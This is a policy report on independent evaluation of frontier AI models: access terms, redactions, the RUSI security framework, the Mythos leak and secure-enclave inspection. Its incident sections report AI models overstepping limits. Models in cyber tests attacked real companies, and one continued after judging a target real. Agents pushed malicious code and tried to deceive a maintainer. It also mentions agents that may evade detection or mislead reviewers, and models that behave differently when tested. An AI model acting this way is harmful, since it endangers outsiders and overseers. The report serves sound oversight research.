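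The institutes found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. One was serious enough that the company redesigned the system instead of patching the flaw. This is good evidence that deep access helps a developer fix its product, but weaker evidence about how safe the product was afterward, because Anthropic wrote the account and gave no figures for how often attacks still succeeded.

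For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence and more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had previously had. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access included each company's most capable internal models and information about how the company used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", or groups of agents running without human knowledge, but did not think the agents could have made these very hard to shut down.

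METR also published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its list of 2026 publications has no such summary for a Google model.

### How many days

METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted just over 11 weeks and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

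The AI Security Institute says it tests models in three tiers, with a worrying result in one triggering the next. The lightest tier uses automated tests that run within a few days, but checking and reporting the results brings the total to one or two weeks. The next tier adds manual work, including new attack strategies, and takes one to two weeks. The deepest takes several weeks and can include experiments on whether people perform a task better with the model's help.

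Less than a week is too short to complete even the lightest tier of review, and it leaves no time to follow up a surprising result. AISI also warns that automated tests alone give low confidence that the evaluator has seen the best the model can do. Finding no problems in such a short review is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

A narrow question can partly make up for the lost time. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

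### What the developer may change or hold back

Developers usually see a review before the public does. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting them correct factual errors, which makes the review better. But feedback can go beyond factual errors, as in the Hugging Face case, where METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They may well be right, but a change of emphasis can still affect how seriously readers take a finding.

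A right to approve what evaluators publish gives the developer much more power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

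Ten days later Anthropic set out three tiers of outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions.

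METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

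Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work and the two sides are still building a relationship. But the public also knows least about new evaluators, and Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable report from them. A favourable report from the first tier should therefore carry less weight than one from METR.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic had a broad right of redaction. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

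The published figures leave plenty of room for that judgement. Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as measured by the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but can't see how the redacted evidence affected METR's choice of "around twice".

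Redactions can also be harmless. OpenAI redacted parts of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers can't reliably judge the damage from the number of redactions, so it matters that METR has the right to tell them whether its findings depended on the missing material.

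### What a redacted review can still tell the public

METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much progress had been accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

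METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to text withheld from the public. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of the public report cannot check whether the withheld passages support its claims, but a reviewer with this access can tell them without revealing what the passages contain.

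### Attempts to agree on common terms

In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page accord doesn't cover how evaluators should work, and several groups have tried to fill in the details.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025. It describes three purposes for them: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and that the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. It presents this as current practice among its members and does not prescribe a standard.

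According to the Forum, an assessor can check a developer's work by rerunning the tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion. The last two can expose bad reasoning, but they can miss errors in how the company ran the tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of the third kind.

Evaluators have also drafted terms. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, among the evaluation methodology standards METR has contributed to. In September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The next month, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and the limits of their access.

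*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the auditing institute AVERI and collaborators in January 2026, is the most ambitious proposal. It would have auditors examine the whole company, including its security, computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

| | Industry report (2025) | Auditing proposal (January 2026) | Evaluators' letter (September 2026) | Anthropic's top tier (October 2026) |
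|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent judgement | Disclosed finances, standard contracts, cooling-off periods | Protection from retaliation | No equity in the developer, no financial or operational dependence on it |
| Access | Depends on the model, its use, the assessor and the risk | Model internals, training, computing, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit | Broad access to the companies | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions |
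| Publication | Recommendations that help the developer decide | Full report to the board and sometimes regulators; the public may get a summary or redacted version | Evaluators control their findings | No veto; narrow redactions that the evaluator can criticise |

The auditing proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. These are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe the access a reviewer gets for one kind of test. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which it sets as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company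 more broadly.

Auditors assume even less at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so no current review can rule out that a determined developer misled the reviewers. METR's assessment doesn't fit neatly into any level. METR saw far more internal information than a typical reviewer, but it studied one question and relied largely on the company's own data.

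### Why developers set limits, and the replies

Anthropic's engineers held frequent technical sessions with the government testers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Developers worry about staff time and delayed releases, but much of the work could be done well before a launch or after it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring for those that change quickly. METR's 11-week assessment wasn't tied to a launch. New models would still need testing before release, but there would be less to do in those weeks.

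Confidentiality is harder to settle. Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, and that published details could help malicious users. McCandlish gave another reason for the redactions in METR's assessment. He said that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were justified.

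His argument is serious, though he acknowledged that Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing the evidence itself. She thinks the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young that auditors have no settled methods to apply and few standardised claims to verify. AISI has similarly said that the science is too new for evaluators to certify a system as safe. If experts can reasonably read the same evidence differently, a verdict from one trusted organisation is a poor substitute for letting others see the evidence.

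Anthropic's answer is to give a few outsiders deep access and let them report their conclusions. It compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its regulator or decide what the examiner may pass on to the authorities. McCandlish's reasons for secrecy apply to publishing the evidence where competitors can read it. They are much weaker reasons to withhold an unredacted report from a regulator, one of the recipients that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

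## Security risks of letting reviewers in: the RUSI framework

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit what reviewers can see, but the risks vary widely. A stolen password, a copied model and a leaked test report require different precautions, and a reviewer who only sends prompts creates fewer risks than one who can retrain the model. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues tried to match each kind of access with the risks it creates and the measures that reduce them, to give developers and evaluators something more specific to negotiate over.

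### Who took part, and what the paper leaves out

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted some experts individually. Altogether they heard from 39 people, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts. Participants and other specialists commented on drafts in January and February 2026.

Google sponsored the project. The project's web page, RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, lists members from Google, Google DeepMind, METR, Irregular and Faculty, but lists nobody as affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic. The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The choice of subject still suits a developer that has to decide how much access to give, since the paper covers the risks to the company of admitting reviewers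 in much more detail than the risks to the public of keeping them out.

The framework covers only closed models, and only reviewers who work independently or for evaluation companies. It leaves out regulators and law enforcement, so it doesn't deal with a government that wants to see a model first. It concentrates on what people do, on purpose or by mistake, and mostly sets aside models that misbehave by themselves, an omission that became important within three months.

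### Seven risks and one outcome

Three of the seven risk categories concern the developer's investment in the model. One is model theft, which means obtaining a working copy by taking the weights or by distillation (training a new model on the original's answers). The paper's example is OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have abused its API, which any customer can use, to distill its models through large-scale automated querying.

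Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trained its model to build a similar one. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputers. Hurel and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had used the information to replicate a model.

Model manipulation means altering a model so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it afterwards, such as by planting a backdoor. One example is WormGPT, a tool for criminals launched in 2023, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on data about malware. Making it required no special access, because the original model's weights were already public.

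A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around a model's safeguards without changing the model. In 2025 Aim Security Labs found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's private data. The paper acknowledges that this is not strictly a jailbreak, because the instructions came from content the assistant read and not from its user.

Credential compromise means an attacker gets a third party's login, and access persistence means a login still works after the authorised period ends. Either can make any of the other harms possible. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data from Salesforce.

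The example for access persistence is weaker. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder open online. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI. No one had kept access after their authorisation ended, and there is no evidence that anyone misused the contents. The paper also dates the event to July 2024, while the news report it cites is from July 2025.

The example for the remaining category, accidental exposure, is the closest to an outside review. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. "Accidental" describes Meta's role better than that of whoever uploaded the file. The case also shows that an approval process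 achieves little if approved people receive a file they can copy.

The paper treats weaponisation as a possible outcome of the seven risks. Weaponisation means using a model's abilities to cause harm, whether or not the user obtained access legitimately. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

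Of the eight examples, only the LLaMA case involved outsiders whom a developer had approved to study a model. The others involved paying customers, an employee, an open model, business software and a training contractor. Hurel and colleagues say their examples are not necessarily specific to evaluations. They are good evidence that these attacks and mistakes happen, but weak evidence that admitting reviewers makes them more common.

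### How the matrix rates access

The access–risk matrix lists types of access down the side and the eight categories across the top. Most cells contain a short description of what could go wrong and a rating. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps the attacker but isn't the main mechanism, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited.

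The four rows shown here as columns cover what reviewers most often ask for. A dash means the paper gives no rating for that combination.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
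| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |

Querying rates high for jailbreaks because an attacker finds them by sending prompts and studying which ones the model refuses. It rates medium for theft because of distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the outputs. Read access to a model's internals rates high for both theft and accidental exposure, because someone who has it may be able to copy the weights directly, and a badly configured storage service could expose them to everybody.

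Access to change the model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other row. Someone with this access could plant a backdoor, strip out the safety training, or keep making unauthorised changes for as long as the access lasts. Training data is most useful for building a similar model, because the methods and data pipelines serve as a blueprint. It could also help an attacker decide which data to poison. The other four rows cover configuration (such as system prompts), the results of the developer's own tests, the tools and software around the model, and the computing infrastructure.

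### One request, worked through

Suppose a reviewer asks to query and fine-tune an unreleased model, which is roughly what AL2, the middle of the three access levels, allows. The developer would look at the rows for querying and for changing internals. The paper has no rule for combining rows, but a cautious developer could use the higher rating for each risk. A separate list in the paper gives the controls for each risk and shows whether the developer is responsible for each control or shares that responsibility with the reviewer.

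| Risk | Higher rating | Developer's responsibility | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | High | None listed | None listed |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time-limited testing; agreed procedure for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | High | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting; duty to tell the developer about dual-use abilities within a set number of hours; protection for good-faith research |
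| Access persistence | High | Logins that expire automatically | Regular checks; offboarding; end dates in the contract |
| Model theft | Medium | Watermarked outputs; an environment that blocks exports | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing and destroying data |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Secure environments and tools that prevent data loss | Security training; duty to report incidents |
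| Credential compromise | Medium | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; minimum necessary privileges | Monitoring for unusual activity; assessment of the reviewer's security before access begins |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Narrow interfaces; need-to-know approval; checks on query patterns | Ban on logging data for distillation |

The checklist is useful to developers but has a serious gap. It lists no controls for model manipulation, which is one of the main reasons that changing a model is rated so dangerous. The closest measure is isolated fine-tuning, listed under jailbreaks, which lets the developer train a separate copy of the model on the reviewer's examples, give only the reviewer access to it, and delete it when the review ends.

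If reviewers only upload training examples and the developer keeps their fine-tuned copy separate, the high rating for manipulation overstates the risk. The paper describes manipulation as a lasting change that affects all subsequent users, but no customer would use the reviewer's copy. The medium rating for theft also assumes that an attacker could take the weights directly, which these reviewers cannot do. Both ratings come from a row that groups fine-tuning with write access to the weights. A developer who read only the ratings could therefore refuse fine-tuning as too dangerous, even though experiments on open-weight models suggest that it improves reviewers' findings more than most other forms of access.

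Some of the controls also make the review worse. A reviewer looking for a rare answer may have to ask the same question tens of thousands of times. A limit on API access could prevent this, and a check for suspicious query patterns could mistake it for distillation. Hurel and colleagues want to limit the attack surface "without limiting the evaluation surface", but they give no method for deciding when the findings lost to a precaution outweigh the reduction in risk.

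The framework assigns every technical control to the developer, most procedures and all contract terms to both sides jointly, and no control to the reviewer alone. This makes sense as long as the reviewer works inside an environment that the developer has built, but less sense when the reviewer builds the test.

### Four patterns and three proposals

Hurel and colleagues draw four lessons from the matrix. First, every type of access carries some risk, so even black-box reviews need precautions, because an attacker can use limited access to look for a way to get more. Second, changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, while querying the model and seeing internal test results are the least risky overall. Third, compromised credentials and lingering access make every other threat worse, so managing and revoking logins is essential in any review. Fourth, the ratings are subjective.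 For example, training data shows how a developer built a model and test results show where it is weak, and which is more sensitive depends on what the attacker wants.

The printed ratings only partly support the second and third lessons. Changing internals does rate highest, but querying has one high rating and configuration has none, and each has four medium ratings. If lingering access amplifies threats for every kind of access, the matrix should rate it for every kind. Yet it has no rating for people who read internals, training data or test results, even though a former reviewer whose login still opened the weights would surely be a problem.

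The first action Hurel and colleagues propose is a common language for access. They adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 but define them differently from the proposal that introduced them. The original AL1 includes the chain of thought and the system prompt, which Hurel and colleagues move to AL2. Two companies could therefore each promise "AL1 access" and give reviewers different things.

The RUSI framework also proposes shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access. Reviewers would request only the access their tests need, and evaluators would learn from security professionals, who have long experience with stolen credentials. The last proposal is to keep revising the framework as evidence accumulates. Developers and evaluators would share information about incidents, and a joint body could coordinate this, as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does for technology companies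 dealing with terrorist content.

Standards usually take years to write, and models change every few months. In her June commentary for RUSI, Hurel accepted this objection and suggested working in phases. Developers and governments would first agree on a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosures and published criteria for what triggers a review, and leave formal standards for later. That seems realistic if someone takes charge of the vocabulary. Hurel names several bodies that could do such work, but none has the authority to make developers use the result.

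### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and say may change with context. The ratings are based on research, public reports of incidents and the workshops, but the paper doesn't record how much the experts agreed on each one. Better data may not exist, because companies disclose few incidents and nobody has set up a comprehensive system for reporting them.

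The ratings measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. If a model is already on sale, every customer can try to jailbreak it, so giving a reviewer the same access adds almost no danger, but the rating is still high. A developer needs to know how much risk a reviewer adds, and the matrix doesn't separate that from the risk that public access already creates.

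The matrix leaves out the evaluator's size and security and the model's capabilities, which are probably the facts that matter most to the developer's decision. If two evaluators asked for identical access, it would give the same ratings to one with six staff and hardware keys and one with 50 contractors who share passwords. It would also give the same ratings to a model that writes mediocre code and one that finds unknown flaws in operating systems. Hurel and colleagues do say that developers should adapt the framework to their circumstances, and their controls include an assessment of the evaluator's security.

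Hurel and colleagues cited sources in the matrix to show which risks are well documented and which are theoretical. The columns for credential compromise and access persistence have no citations, although the paper treats both as threats to every kind of review. The paper also counts the types of access inconsistently. The summary refers to six, the chapter on the matrix refers to seven, and the printed matrix has eight rows. The eighth row appears because the matrix separates training data from test results, which earlier tables combine. These inconsistencies don't affect any rating, but they are awkward in a paper that asks others to settle on common terms.

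Little reaction to the framework has been published so far. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* summarises a discussion of the work at RUSI Europe on 12 May, and mentions no dispute over individual ratings. Participants argued that reviewers need deeper access. Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so a reviewer with only API access may see behaviour that customers won't. Reading the raw chain of thought and the model's internal representations might reveal this, but it would require the kind of access that the matrix rates as high-risk for theft and exposure.

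### The Mythos leak

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tests the framework better than most of the paper's own examples. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the users belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where the model was. Bloomberg, which broke the story, saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

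The group reportedly kept using the model but avoided offensive hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

A developer consulting the matrix would have found this risk in the row for querying, where one cell describes evaluators' credentials that leak or are inadequately safeguarded or shared. The cell is rated only medium. By the paper's own definition it arguably deserves to be high, because the group would have found it much harder to get in without the contractor's login. The workshops took place months before the leak, so the experts had identified the danger in advance.

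The controls would have helped to different degrees. Multifactor authentication and hardware keys stop someone who has stolen a password, but they do little against a contractor who willingly shares access. Limiting each login to the models its holder is working on would have been more useful, because the group apparently got in by guessing the location of a model. Monitoring for unusual activity might have caught the group later, but its members avoided hacking tasks, which made them harder to notice.

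The number of people with access also mattered. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was "bound to happen" and estimated that thousands of people at the companies in Project Glasswing probably had access. Most of them had access to use the model, not to review it. The risk of a review likewise depends heavily on headcount. A developer that gives six named people access to a model's activations may be taking less risk than one that gives thousands of people chat access, whatever the ratings for each type of access.

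### When the reviewer's own test goes wrong

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed failures of a different kind. Its models had been taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model breaks into simulated computer systems to find hidden information. The security evaluator Irregular ran some of the test environments. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models attacked real organisations, which they believed were part of the exercise.

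In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was probably real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

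OpenAI reported the same type of failure in early August, also in Irregular's testing (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). Irregular told OpenAI that it had fixed the problems and added safeguards. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and by 10 September it had identified four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four (Stan, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 2026).

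The matrix does not cover this kind of incident. The most relevant row, for tools and surrounding software, has ratings only for safety bypass and lingering access. Accidental exposure is unrated there and wouldn't fit anyway, because the paper defines it as the release of sensitive information about a model. Weaponisation comes closest, but it requires an adversary, and here there was none. The other categories concern harm to the developer and its model, not to a company uninvolved in the review that finds the model under test inside its systems.

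The omission follows from the decision to set aside models that misbehave, not from a lack of relevant expertise, since Irregular had a representative on the RUSI taskforce. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed both its operational security and the models, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. A framework that covers only human error and malice can't describe a risk that arises from human error and a model's misbehaviour together.

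Some of the paper's controls would still have been useful. A security assessment of the evaluator before access began might have found the open route to the internet, and a joint standard for test environments would have made clear who was responsible for checking. Anthropic has since promised more rigorous checks on infrastructure run by outside partners, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

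AISI had its own incident that summer, after deliberately giving agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. Help Net Security reports that the agents, running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted malicious code to an open-source project and tried to trick a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

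Hurel and colleagues' framework, which they did not write for a government tester, assigns every technical measure on its list to the developer. AISI's response shows that a reviewer also has to build some into its own systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that the institute took two technical measures, tightening its controls on internet access and monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could then resume most of its work.

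## Technical ways to allow inspection without handing over the model

Contracts and login rules limit what reviewers do with sensitive material after they receive it. Engineers have also looked for ways to let reviewers study a model without holding its weights. Some of these methods also hide the reviewer's tests from the developer, so the questions can't end up in the model's training, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

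Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, set out options for inspecting general-purpose AI securely. They preferred to bring reviewers onto the developer's premises but judged this "currently unfeasible", so they mapped the threats to remote access instead. To counter these, they proposed access-controlled interfaces, sealed hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption (computing on data that stays encrypted), backed by legal safeguards. Developers and evaluators have since tried several of these, and on-site review has proved more feasible than Tlaie and Farrell thought.

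### An interface that runs the reviewer's analysis

An extended API accepts both text and instructions for examining the model as it runs. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model can tell a test from an ordinary request. The reviewer sends a few thousand labelled examples of each and names a layer to examine. The developer's server checks that its rules permit the operation, then runs the model with hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. The server trains a simple classifier on these activations to separate the two kinds of prompt and sends back only the classifier's accuracy.

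*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a system along these lines designed by Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked. Reviewers could record activations, alter them, see which parts of the model handle each input, and measure how small changes to the input affect the result. The system restricts and monitors what they export.

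How well this protects the developer depends on what leaves the server. Raw activations reveal more about the model than a classifier's accuracy does. Even the length of one layer's list of activations reveals the model's width, which developers usually keep secret.

The reviewer gets much less protection. The developer's servers process the questions in plain text, and the reviewer has to trust that the developer ran the analysis on the right model, returned the real result and kept no copy of the questions. The reviewer can run only the analyses that the developer permits. A reviewer who notices an odd pattern may have to wait for the developer's engineers to add a function before investigating it.

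Building the interface takes staff time, but many reviewers can then share it. It runs slowly because software that serves language models normally records the whole sequence of instructions for one step and replays it with a single command. Hooks can't run during a replay, so the server has to issue each instruction separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the same job took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with hooks, about 3.5 times as long. That would be far too slow for a public service but is tolerable for a few thousand test prompts.

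### Rooms on the developer's premises

In a supervised room, reviewers work on the developer's computers and take away only what the developer has cleared. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. The best-documented AI case is the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's limits.

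The three reviewers read raw reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets from staff. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the rest.

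The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the cyber filters that had been getting in the way. But the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled the reviewers on purpose.

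Inspection in a secure room protects the weights well but does little to protect the reviewers' independence. The developer has to trust a few people not to leak the secrets they remember, and the reviewers have to trust the developer to supply complete records. Any secret tests the reviewers bring will run on the developer's machines, where the developer could copy them.

Apollo Research has proposed a remote version for studying models partway through training. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), evaluators would read the models' raw reasoning in bulk on developer-controlled machines that limit how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take about three months. The limit would not protect secrets that fit on a page, such as an outline of how the developer trained the model, because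 a page would take only a fraction of a second to copy.

### Sealed hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, can protect both sides. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine would see only scrambled data.

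Remote attestation lets an outsider check what the enclave is running. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprints. Before sending any data, each side

- supplies a random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report;
- checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate;
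- compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to.

The report also contains a key for an encrypted channel into that enclave. A matching fingerprint shows only that the enclave is running the expected software. To know what that software does, someone has to read the source code, rebuild it and get the same fingerprint.

This still leaves a problem when two parties share an enclave. The developer brings weights and the code that runs them, the reviewer brings questions and grading code, and either side's code may contain secrets. If the reviewer approves code without reading it, that code might send the questions to the developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source software PySyft, lets each side black out parts of its code, but those parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The reviewer can then approve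 code without seeing all of it.

Both sides must trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude against them. They must also trust the chip maker's lowest-level software, which is closed-source, and assume that everything above it has no serious bugs.

### What the enclave pilots achieved

OpenMined first tried this across organisations with AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

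In an August 2026 trial with real secrets, the auditing institute AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, cheap model, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about harmful content.

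The trial showed that two organisations could run such a test, but the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, according to MINT Research.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The joint technical report qualifies this claim. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model from open-source parts within the project, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's services sign and verify the attestation report.

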